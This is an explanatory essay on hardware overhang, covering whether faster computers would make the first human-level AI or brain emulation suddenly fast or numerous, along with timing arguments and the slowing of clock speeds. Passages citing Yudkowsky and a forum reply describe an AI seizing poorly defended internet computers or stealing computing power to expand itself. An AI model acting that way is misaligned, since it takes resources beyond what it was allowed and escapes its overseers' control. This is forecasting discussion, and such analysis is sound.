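# Hardware overhang: would faster computers make the first human-level AI or brain emulation suddenly very fast?

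## What is a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is the computing power available when human-level AI software first works, beyond what one such system needs to run at human speed. Human-level AI here means software that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human. The term comes from AI forecasting, where it is relevant to how abruptly human-level AI would arrive. Computers keep improving whether or not anyone knows how to write that software, so the computers available when it first works could be barely adequate or far more powerful than it needs.

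Suppose two labs have equally good programmers and the same program for a human-level AI or brain emulation, but different amounts of computing power. The first lab gets the program working on the largest machine it can afford, which can barely hold one copy. That system thinks no faster than a person, perhaps much slower, and costs far more to run than a person would cost to hire. The second lab first runs the program on a machine a thousand times larger. It could have a thousand working systems by that evening, or perhaps ten that each do a month's work in a morning.

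The forecasting group AI Impacts draws much the same contrast. Its *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time the software does, so that once there is one such system there are probably a great many. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first system is very expensive and stays rare. Human-level AI is hardware-limited when the last thing missing is affordable computing power, and software-limited when it is knowing how to use that power. Muehlhauser and Bostrom were describing the software-limited case in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) when they wrote that AIs copied across the world's computers could quickly outnumber humans, and might think thousands or millions of times faster.

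### The ratio

The size of an overhang is easiest to handle as a fraction:

overhang ratio = computing power available when the software first works ÷ computing power one system needs to run at human speed

A ratio of 1 means there is no surplus. Below 1, the system is slower than a human. At 0.1, for example, it takes ten days to do a human's day of work. The lab with the oversized machine has a ratio of 1,000.

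Both halves of the fraction are measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs a machine does per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Analysts often measure large stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that put the human brain at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. If a human-level program needed as much, a machine of 10^18 FLOP/s would have a ratio between 100 and 1,000. But a program may use arithmetic much more or much less efficiently than neurons do, so it could need far fewer or far more FLOP/s than the brain.

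Present-day AI systems use computing power for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs it. A language model at inference reads and writes tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long. The denominator of the fraction includes only the computing power needed for inference, which can be tiny compared with what training took. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, attributes the risk to this gap: a system that takes a lot of computing power to build but little to run could, once built, run on many comparatively slow machines.

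Price-performance is computing power per dollar. When it improves, the same budget buys more computing power, which raises the numerator and therefore the ratio, with no change to the software. Estimates of price-performance depend heavily on what one counts. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) put the cost of a day of computing at 10^15 FLOP/s at about $1,000, using the assumptions behind a cost estimate for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He got about $25 when he used a much cheaper graphics card and counted its specialised matrix circuits.

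Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a program needs to reach a given level of performance, and improving it shrinks the denominator. For example, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish plays at the same rating on a 100 MHz PC processor from 1994. On that evidence, hardware good enough for world-championship chess was on sale three years before the match, but nobody yet had software that could play that well on it. Chess may overstate the size of overhangs in general, though, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and according to the same post, neural-network chess programs adapt less well to slow hardware than classical ones do.

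The chess result also shows why the definition needs a date. *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023), another LessWrong post, describes an informal poll of the author's friends. The most common answer was that an overhang means enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough given arbitrarily good methods, so the claim means almost nothing until someone specifies the methods. One commenter replied that it still matters whether AI researchers are an insight or two away from needing far less computing power. It does, but that is a question about the odds of a discovery. Measuring the ratio when the software first works, with the program as it stands that day, separates the overhang from those odds. Any later efficiency gains belong to the takeoff, the period between the first human-level AI and AI far beyond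 human ability.

The fraction applies to brain emulation too. A brain emulation, or upload, is a computer model of a particular brain, built from a detailed scan, that behaves as the brain did. Its makers would need the scan, a good enough model of the brain's parts and the computing power to run it, but not a full theory of thought. The denominator is the computing power needed to simulate the brain at whatever level of detail turns out to matter.

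### Speed, copies or a larger system

Whoever owns the surplus can spend it on speed, on copies, or on a larger and more capable system. Speed here means serial speed: how fast one running system gets through steps that must follow one another, compared with a human doing the same work. Copies are separate instances of the same system running at the same time. If *n* is the number of copies, *s* the speed of each relative to a human, and *k* the computing power each needs at human speed, as a multiple of what the original system needs, then at best

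*n* × *s* × *k* = overhang ratio

A ratio of 1,000 would be enough to run a thousand copies at human speed, one copy at a thousand times human speed, or ten copies of a system ten times as demanding, each at ten times human speed. "At best" matters most for *s*, because adding hardware to one system does not always speed it up in proportion. Sandberg (2018) observes that computing power still seems far from any fundamental limit, while communication speed has already reached one.

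The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme versions of these in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the three to the ways a baker may be better, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

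The formula treats a tenfold gain in speed and a tenfold gain in copies as costing the same, but the gain in speed is more useful. The guide gives the example of searching for one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Copies help when the work can be split into parts done at the same time, but even then they spend time communicating. The guide concludes that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. It answers the objection that groups bring a variety of knowledge and approaches by arguing that one fast system could try varied approaches in turn.

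People disagree about how much a large number of extra minds would achieve, even when the minds are human. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one participant claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew, so total output stayed flat. He blamed poor organisation, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had simply taken the easy discoveries. The participant didn't provide the data, so his claim is weak evidence, but the two explanations have different implications for AI copies. If organisation is the bottleneck, a thousand copies organised like a human research field might add very little, but they might add a lot if organised better. If the easy discoveries are gone, the copies would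 make progress, but each would contribute less over time.

Hutter asks whether extra computing power makes anything more intelligent. He imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world. If the extra power speeds up the minds and their world together, the inhabitants notice no change unless they can see the outside world, whose people would seem "slower (but not dumber)". If all the extra power goes to adding inhabitants instead, each still has a fixed amount of computing power, so individual intelligence stays bounded, even with better algorithms. The society might invent things faster, and one might even regard it as a more intelligent whole, but Hutter sees no clear positive link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the outcome.

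The remaining option is to give each mind more computing power for each decision, and how much this helps depends on the task and the algorithm. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe is easy, so extra computation can't improve on it. Perfect play at chess exists but is out of practical reach, and more computation can keep bringing a program closer to it. Many AI programs return better answers the longer they run. With unlimited computation, some of them would reach the best possible answer in simple, well-defined search and planning problems, but Hutter notes that they level off short of it in more realistic learning problems.

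An actual overhang would differ from Hutter's uniform speed-up because only the AI would be faster, while courts, laboratories and customers would keep their usual pace. Hutter argues that an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, up to some limit set by the available information. A lawyer with a thousand hours to prepare for every hour of a trial would argue better than one who improvised, but still wouldn't know what tomorrow's witness was going to say. Speed therefore improves the quality of decisions somewhat, though not at a fixed rate. Hutter grants that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, but he insists that there is more to intelligence than speed, since humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

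Spending the surplus on a larger system could bring the biggest gain, if the software improves with size. AI Impacts considers software that, on twice the hardware, performs more than twice as well as a human. Scaled up further, it might yield something 64 times as costly as a human and almost incomparably better at thinking. There is some precedent for this in Brundage (2015), *Modeling Progress in AI*, which describes how faster chips let researchers train neural networks with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on more data, and so solve harder tasks. Brundage distinguishes performing better from performing faster, and says that hardware and software contribute to both. However, a larger neural network usually has to be trained separately, so using a surplus this way takes longer than copying a model that already works.

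### Whose computing power?

Most of the confusion over the word "overhang" comes from the numerator, "computing power available". People have used the word for one company's spare machines, the world's stock of chips, and money not yet spent on chips.

A company could immediately switch its own machines to a new system, including the ones that trained it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) bases a forecast on reusing the training machines. The world's stock of chips is much larger, but most of it belongs to other people and is in use for other work, so somebody would have to rent it, buy it or break into it. If a developer owned one per cent of the world's chips, a ratio of 50 on its own machines would be 5,000 on all the world's chips.

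The worldwide sense fits AI Impacts' definition, which refers to diverting large quantities of hardware to AI. It also underlies an old argument for advancing AI quickly, that if the smartest AIs always needed nearly all the world's computing hardware, no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of very fast minds. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes this argument and rejects it. One objection to the worldwide measure, raised in the discussion under *Taboo "compute overhang"*, is that forecasts should consider how much hardware a lab uses and how much it could use if it wanted, not the global supply. That seems right for the first few days after such a system arrives. Over the following months, a successful developer could rent or buy much more hardware, limited by the existing world stock until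 factories add to it.

In July 2020, Jones described an overhang of unspent money. He estimated that the computing for training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. He thought a project a hundred times larger, at $1 billion or more, was immediately affordable. But even with enough money, the supply of chips could have been a limit. By his figures, GPT-3's $5 million worth of processors came to about 1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales for one quarter, so a single project a hundred times the size would have needed about a full quarter's sales, and several at once could have exhausted the supply. Jones thought manufacturers would struggle to expand production within months.

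A newer usage is more about building systems than running them. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) measures an overhang by how much the leading labs could improve their systems in a short time, mainly through bigger training runs, if they chose to and no rule stopped them. This usage comes up mostly in debates over pausing AI. An overhang in this sense can be large even when the ratio defined above is small.

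From here on, "hardware overhang" without a qualifier means chips that already exist anywhere in the world and that their owners could make available to the new system. It doesn't include money that could pay for chips not yet made. Figures for a single developer's machines are labelled as such.

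## Why would human-level AI that arrives later be expected to start out faster?

As long as the price-performance of hardware improves, the later the software for human-level AI arrives, the more computing power there will be to run it. At a conference on computing and philosophy in Munich in October 2010, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University argued that human-level AI should therefore speed up gradually if it arrives early, but be very fast or very numerous almost at once if it arrives late. Sandberg summarised the argument the next day in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). "Singularity" here means an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones.

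### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg were responding to an older forecast that they called the hardware argument. Sandberg attributes versions of it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the technology writer James Martin. It has three premises:

1. Computers as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by, for example, 2040.
2. Once they are cheap, human-level AI will follow within 30 years.
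3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion.

An intelligence explosion should therefore happen by 2070. The conference paper itself, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), gives a tighter version of the argument, in which developing the software probably takes no more than two decades once the hardware is cheap. It concludes only that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

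The first premise combines a forecast about computers with an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects blog posts and comments from 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that Moravec's 1988 forecast of the computing power of 2008 was more or less right. Moravec based it on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He spent fewer pages on his claim that the supercomputers of 2008 would match a human brain. Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed and that a desktop computer from 1996 might be enough, though he called this a very rough guess with no real numbers behind it.

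Sandberg found the first premise quite plausible and the third moderately so, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics of the argument, among them Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers, usually attack the second, because people could have a powerful computer without knowing how to make it think. Some proponents had tried to explain where the software would come from. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's processing power and also considered how neuroscience might supply the software, by showing programmers how brains build up their abilities from the bottom up.

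Shulman and Sandberg examined how much hardware improvements had helped AI. According to Sandberg, better hardware had brought impressive gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. But in many fields hardware and progress were only weakly linked, and software improvements often seemed to bring bigger jumps. Between 1970 and 2010, hardware capacity grew a billionfold and the number of people in computer science grew twentyfold, but machine intelligence grew far less.

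Sandberg argued that AI research has serial bottlenecks. The necessary ideas are rare, and researchers can't build on an experiment until they have its results. Ten thousand people probably can't get more done in one year than a thousand people can in ten. If that's right, extra researchers and faster computers do little to make the software arrive sooner, and progress should be slow and intermittent.

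That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2010, before the successes of large neural networks. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a blog post, quotes a later diagnosis by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of those networks. He listed four problems that had held them back, including computers that were millions of times too slow. Some of what looked like a shortage of ideas was therefore a shortage of computing power. The timing argument doesn't depend on settling this, because Shulman and Sandberg worked out what would follow in either case.

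### Hardware last or software last

Suppose researchers know how to write the program and are waiting only for a machine that can run it. Sandberg expected the first system to appear close to the limit of what they could afford, on the future counterpart of the supercomputer Sequoia or of Google's servers, with almost nothing left over for a second copy. The owners could add copies or speed only as hardware got cheaper, so an intelligence explosion would at first grow no faster than Moore's law or whatever had replaced it.

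The economist James Miller described such a case in the 2008 debate. He was discussing brain emulations, but the economics would be the same for other AI. He imagined a group that has $300 million to spend on hardware and starts as soon as that sum is enough. If the group needs only a thousand hours of computing to prove that the system works, it can rent off-peak time on roughly $3 billion worth of machines. Miller thought people would do this for the prestige of being first, even at a large loss. The system might take ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one, which gives a ratio of 0.1 on the rented machines.

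Those machines would be only part of the world's stock, and if they made up a hundredth of it, the worldwide ratio would be 10. Sandberg's early case is therefore better supported as a claim about what one project can afford than about all the world's chips.

If software is the last ingredient, hardware passes the level that the program will need and keeps improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, the same research budget buys far more computing power than one system uses, so they can immediately run many copies, run the system faster, or run a larger version. Sandberg concluded that an optimist about software should expect an early intelligence explosion that starts gradually, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. He considered the sharp kind more dangerous because most societies would be unprepared for it.

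Sandberg assumed that an AI's "effective intelligence" is proportional to the hardware it runs on, however its owners use that hardware. This assumption is generous, because Hutter questioned whether more minds or faster minds amount to more intelligence, and a system with a thousandfold hardware surplus may achieve much less than a thousand times as much. Even so, such a system should achieve more in its first month than one that starts with no surplus.

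### Earlier and later versions

Yudkowsky used the phrase "hardware overhang" in a December 2008 post, two years before the Munich talk. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson, who, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones. Yudkowsky listed several ways it might instead be abrupt, two of which involve spare hardware.

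One reason is a sudden gain in resources. Yudkowsky imagines an AI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds some legal way to rent a great many. He notes that brain size in the human line grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. For an AI somewhere between brute-force search and human understanding, he guesses that ten thousand times the computing power might make self-improvement only ten times faster. If the same relation held throughout, a 1,024-fold hardware overhang would make self-improvement less than six times faster.

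Yudkowsky described what he called a subtler sort of hardware overhang, which concerns serial speed. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles per second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times per second. He suspected that the brain's enormous parallelism mostly compensates for its neurons' slowness, and that a medium-sized cluster with the right program could think much faster than a human even with less total computing power than a brain. In other words, he guessed that the denominator of the overhang ratio is small. He expected a jump for the same reason Sandberg later gave in the software-limited case, which was that hardware had run far ahead of AI theory, so success could bring a "huge, discontinuous jolt".

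Shulman took part in the same debate, and his contribution explains why a large surplus might produce an explosion as well as a large workforce. He was writing about emulated researchers who improve their own software. Let *h* be the hardware available, *e* the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run, and *s* the total research done so far, in researcher-years. Then

rate of growth of *s* = *h* × *e*

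and *e* itself rises as *s* accumulates, because research makes the software more efficient. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, then *s* grows exponentially, and a thousand times the hardware makes the growth rate a thousand times higher. More realistically, each improvement is harder to find than the last. With little hardware, a small gain in efficiency adds few researchers, and the growing difficulty may cancel their contribution. With a great deal of hardware, the same gain adds an army of them. Hanson agreed that early efficiency gains could be large, but expected the easy ones to run out quickly.

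Bostrom calls the idea "computing overhang". *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which he wrote with Muehlhauser, gives it as one of two reasons control could pass suddenly from humans to machines. The other is AI that improves itself. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gives a reason the software might arrive all at once. He uses "recalcitrance" to mean how strongly a system resists further improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another instalment of the reading-group guide, he argues that the recalcitrance of AI algorithms could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready.

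According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks faster hardware progress would probably bring a larger overhang and a faster intelligence explosion, leaving people less opportunity to respond and making it harder to limit how much hardware an AI can reach. Faster progress would also help small projects compete, and he thinks they are less likely to be careful about safety. But he adds that better hardware makes AI arrive sooner, because developers with more computing power can get by with less understanding. Arriving sooner tends to reduce the overhang.

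### How the surplus grows with delay

The argument is easy to put into a formula. Let *d* be the number of years in which price-performance doubles, and let *D* be the delay, the number of years between the date when a given budget first buys enough hardware to run the program at human speed and the date when the program first works. The overhang ratio is 1 at the beginning of the delay and doubles every *d* years, so

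overhang ratio = 2^(*D*/*d*)

| Delay | *d* = 2 years | *d* = 3 years | *d* = 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 102 | 32 |
| 30 years | about 33,000 | 1,024 | 181 |

The second premise of the hardware argument puts an upper limit on *D*. Moravec and Solomonoff's forecast allows a very large overhang, even though it looks like a prediction of early AI. If the software can take up to 30 years after the hardware is cheap, then with a two-year doubling time the overhang can reach a factor of about 33,000. With the two decades in Shulman and Sandberg's paper, the maximum is 1,024.

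Human-level AI that arrives later would start out faster because more hardware would be available, but it would be no faster in any particular year than if it had arrived earlier. Suppose hardware suffices in 2030 and price-performance doubles every two years. Whether the software first works in 2030 or 2050, the original budget buys 1,024 times the necessary hardware by 2050, ignoring anything AI has contributed in the meantime. If the software works in 2030, people see that multiple grow from 1 over twenty years, whereas if it first works in 2050, they get the whole increase at once.

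If serial speed is limited, a later AI starts out faster only up to that limit. Suppose no system can run at more than ten times human speed, however much hardware it has. An overhang of 1,024 would then allow about 100 copies at ten times human speed. Research that takes ten years at human speed, with every step depending on the one before, would still take them a year, whereas a single system that could turn the whole overhang into speed would finish in under four days. With a two-year doubling time, a delay of less than seven years is enough for the first system to start at the speed limit, and any further delay adds only copies.

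Nobody knows when the delay begins, or whether it already has. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017, updated in 2020) gives a 30% chance that hardware matching the brain's computations per second at a similar cost already existed. It gives a 45% chance that such hardware would appear between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would appear after 2040, though AI Impacts says it isn't confident in these numbers. If the software first works in 2050, a delay beginning in 2020 would give an overhang of 33,000, and one beginning in 2040 would give 32. Uncertainty about the starting date alone can therefore change the result by a factor of a thousand. It is also uncertain whether AI needs as much computing power as a brain.

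The formula also treats the delay and the doubling time as independent, which they may not be. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* cites Hanson's argument that hardware progress causes much of the progress in algorithms, since faster machines let researchers test more ideas. Faster hardware progress could therefore make the overhang much larger, or make it much smaller by bringing the software forward. Suppose hardware is ten doublings short of what the program needs and the software is 40 years away. With a two-year doubling time, hardware suffices after 20 years and the overhang at arrival is 1,024. If price-performance doubled every year instead, hardware would suffice after 10 years, and the overhang after 40 would be about a billion. But if the faster hardware helped researchers finish the program after 15 years, the overhang would be only 32.

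### Could AI arrive late without a jump?

Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is "late but smooth". This is true only if "late" means long after the hardware is sufficient. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs enormous computing power can coherently expect it to arrive late in the century with no overhang. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* uses estimates of the computing power required that range from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP/s. The highest estimate is a million times the lowest, or about 20 doublings, so with a two-year doubling time, someone who accepts the highest would expect hardware to suffice 40 years later than someone who accepts the lowest.

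Even if the software arrives last, hardware progress may stall before then. If price-performance doubles three times after hardware suffices and then stops, the ratio stays at 8 whether the software takes another ten years or fifty. There is some reason to expect a slowdown. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes Bostrom's claim that roughly constant design effort produced the regular doublings of the past. Thorstad attributes them to increasing effort, which may not be able to increase forever.

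A stall in hardware progress prevents a large overhang only if it comes soon enough. On AI Impacts' estimates, hardware may already be well past the level of the brain, in which case a stall today would leave the existing surplus in place. Factories would also keep making chips at the old price. If the world's stock of hardware grew by 20% a year with no improvement in price-performance, it would still be about six times larger after a decade. A slowdown is more plausible than a complete stop, and lengthening the doubling time from two years to four would cut the overhang after 20 years from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

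A more serious objection is that weaker systems would use the spare hardware first. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that an extremely capable AI will probably be preceded by one that is slightly worse. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* similarly argues that if hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly replace good software, the developers of the first human-level AI would very likely be using a lot of it already.

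Owners of chips that are running weaker systems can switch those systems off and start the new one, so the numerator of the overhang ratio, the hardware available, is unchanged. The denominator, the hardware the new system needs, is larger. Developers with a thousand times more hardware than an efficient program would need have no reason to wait for that program. They can reach the same level sooner with a wasteful one that fills the whole machine, and the overhang at that moment is close to 1. Chess went roughly this way. IBM built Deep Blue, which, as Yudkowsky put it, "searched the raw game tree", rather than wait for a program good enough to win on an ordinary PC. The jump is also smaller if the system being replaced was already almost as good, because moving all the chips to the new one then changes little.

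Another participant in the same discussion replied that the correct algorithm might be so different from applying machine learning and more hardware that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does. Extra hardware would then not have helped anyone get there earlier, and the surplus would still be there. But the commenter admitted that the sudden jump in the software would then need an explanation, which the overhang can't provide. The other reply was that a human-level system could earn or steal computing power that its predecessors could not. The commenter thought this might matter for a small team in a basement but not for a government project that already had all the hardware it wanted.

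Christiano's objection mostly holds despite these replies. A large overhang requires a long delay during which additional hardware could not make up for the missing ideas. Sandberg's serial bottlenecks, if they exist, would cause such a delay, and so would Bostrom's last key insight. But if programs improve steadily as developers give them more computing power, there is much less reason to expect a large overhang.

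Rising budgets could also use up the surplus. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* estimates that human-level AI would cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour to run at 2015 prices. It predicted that organisations would wait until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour, but thought it possible that a few large ones, such as the American or Chinese military, would pay nearly $100 million an hour if progress were highly predictable. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, raising the budget from $1 million to $100 million an hour makes sufficient hardware affordable about 13 years sooner. If the program is ready by then, the first system appears 13 years earlier but uses the whole budget, leaving no money to run a second.

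If the software isn't ready, the money has the opposite effect. Someone could afford to run human-level AI 13 years earlier, but the software would arrive no sooner, so the delay between the two would be 13 years longer. Any chips the organisation buys in the meantime add to the hardware available when the software works. Larger budgets therefore shrink the overhang when hardware is the last thing needed or can substitute for software, and otherwise enlarge it.

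### Could AI arrive early and still jump?

Shulman and Sandberg's early case has its own weakness, which is that creating a system may take far more computing power than running it. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* argues that developers will have to do something like raising a child, many times over, before they get a good enough system, so human-level AI would probably not appear as soon as some organisation could afford to run it. Training would thus cause a delay even if researchers had all the ideas they needed.

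If training takes more computing power than running the finished system, the developer will also have surplus hardware. Suppose training requires machines that could run 1,000 copies of the system at human speed. Human-level AI would then start with a 1,000-fold overhang on its developer's own or rented machines, even if it arrived at the earliest date that hardware allowed. If the software took another 20 years, the overhang would grow to a factor of about a million. A later arrival would still mean faster systems, or at least more of them, but Sandberg's early and gradual case would no longer begin with a single system that barely fits its computer. The 2017 post nevertheless predicts a slow or moderate takeoff, with about 60% confidence that the availability of computing power will be the most important factor in its speed.

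Software could also improve quickly after an early arrival. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether AI systems could become much more capable on existing hardware, through better training methods and network designs alone. Chip production would not limit the pace of such improvements. If the first human-level system needed the largest affordable computer, and researchers then found a way to run it on a hundredth of the computing power, the same computer could run a hundred copies. Such gains could end the gradual phase much sooner than Moore's law would. Even so, Shulman's equation gives a reason to expect a slow start. If there is only enough hardware for one system, and it thinks at a tenth of human speed, it adds very little to the work of the thousands of people already looking for the same improvements.

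## Do newer computers run one program faster, or more programs at once?

Until about 2004, a newer computer usually ran an old program much faster, without anyone changing the program. Since then, most of the improvement has come from computers doing more calculations at the same time. The delay formula uses price-performance, which measures calculations per dollar whether they happen one after another or all at once. A large overhang may therefore add little to the speed of any one system.

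*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the prices and speeds of 253 devices, from adding machines to personal computers, with those of a person calculating by hand. Adjusted for inflation, a given amount of calculation cost about seven trillion times less in 2006 than in 1850. Nearly all of this drop came after the mid-1940s. The cost halved about every 22 months between 1945 and 1980, and about every 13 months after that.

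Nordhaus also recorded clock speed, which is the number of small steps, called cycles, that a processor completes each second. The median machine in his data ran at 25,000 cycles per second in the 1940s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006, a 72,000-fold increase. Its computing power grew about 500 million-fold over the same period. So even in the decades when clock speeds were rising, they accounted for only part of the gain, and the remaining factor of about 7,000 came from getting more done in each cycle.

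Moore's law is a poor guide to speed because it describes the number of transistors on a chip. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001, computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. During that period, transistors were switching faster as well as becoming more numerous. After 2004, transistor counts kept rising, but clock speeds stopped rising.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

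Intel's first single-chip microprocessor, the 4004 of November 1971, ran at up to 740,000 cycles per second, according to *CPU DB*, a processor database by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. By February 2004, an Intel Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 billion cycles per second (3.2 GHz), so clock speeds had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, they would have passed 20 GHz by mid-2011.

*The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter 2004), an article by the programmer Herb Sutter in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, reported that clock speeds fell off their earlier trend around the beginning of 2003. On that trend, desktop computers would already have run at 10 GHz, but Intel's chips ran at 3.4 GHz, and in 2004 the company delayed and then abandoned a 4 GHz chip. The "free lunch" was the extra speed that programmers had been getting from each new chip without rewriting their programs.

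Some well-known charts do not show the break. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, from the website of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, covers the years up to 2016, but its figures from 2001 onwards are projections from a 2002 industry roadmap.

The main cause of the break was heat. For about three decades, chip designers had relied on Dennard scaling, a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by 30%, two transistors fit where there was one, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The voltage can fall by 30% as well. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

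capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance is the electric charge it stores per volt, which also falls by 30%. Each transistor therefore uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half as much power as before. Twice as many of them use the same power in the same area, so the chip becomes faster without getting hotter.

Dennard scaling ended around 2005–7, according to Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025). Voltages could not keep falling, because transistors that run at very low voltages don't switch off completely, so they leak current. If transistors shrink but the voltage stays the same, each one uses 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 times as much power as before, or about the same amount, and the same area of chip gives off twice the heat. Keeping the clock speed constant avoids more than half of that increase. The National Research Council's *The Future of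 Computing Performance* (2011) identifies power as the main reason clock speeds began rising more slowly. Chips were using so much power that higher clock speeds made doubtful economic sense.

A thread is one sequence of instructions, so single-thread performance is the closest measure of how much serial speed a processor offers. According to *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012), it rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or about 52% a year. The same analysis gives benchmark scores for later chips:

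| Date | Chip | Clock speed | Single-thread score | Relative to 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.2 GHz | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| July 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo E6300 | 1.9 GHz | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| September 2008 | Intel Core 2 Duo T9600 | 2.8 GHz | 17.9 | 2.2 |
| July 2010 | Intel Core i3-540 | 3.1 GHz | 24.3 | 3.0 |
| June 2011 | Intel Pentium G850 | 2.9 GHz | 31.7 | 3.9 |

Single programs kept getting faster, because the 2011 chip did more than four times as much per cycle as the 2004 one. But they improved by only about 20% a year, so performance took 3.7 years to double instead of 1.7. Shape of Code plots 9,161 benchmark results from 2017 to 2024 and finds that scores were still rising without higher clock speeds. The fitted trend is a straight line, though, so the percentage gain shrinks each year.

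### Where the gains went

Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on each chip, and they used them to build several processors, called cores. According to an article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, better chips had sped up existing sequential programs for thirty years, but multicore chips help only programs that do several things at once.

Graphics processors take the same approach much further. Their makers designed them to colour millions of pixels at once, so they have thousands of simple arithmetic units working side by side. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary processors have about a tenth of the peak computing power of AI chips. AI chip designers often give up some fast on-chip memory to fit more arithmetic units.

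Less exact arithmetic also helped. A chip that stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32 moves half as much data and needs smaller circuits. Gholami and colleagues credit this change with a more than tenfold increase in computing power. They say that developers can fairly easily run trained models on 4-bit numbers with little loss of accuracy, but that going lower is difficult. Since a number needs at least one bit, only two more halvings are possible, so this source of growth is nearly used up.

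AI developers also connect more chips together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Summit, the leading AI supercomputer at the start of 2019, had 27,648 AI chips, while Colossus, the leader in March 2025, had 200,000.

These changes kept the cost of computing falling. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) accounts for new kinds of chips and cloud computing, and finds that the cost kept falling rapidly after the mid-2000s, with the decline slowing only from the mid-2010s. A graph of price-performance can therefore look smooth across the years when single programs stopped speeding up at the old rate.

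### Better chips and bigger budgets

In 2017, AI Impacts estimated that computing performance per dollar was doubling every 3 to 4.8 years, compared with every 1.2 years over the longer term. AI chips have recently improved faster than the 2017 estimate. In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years.

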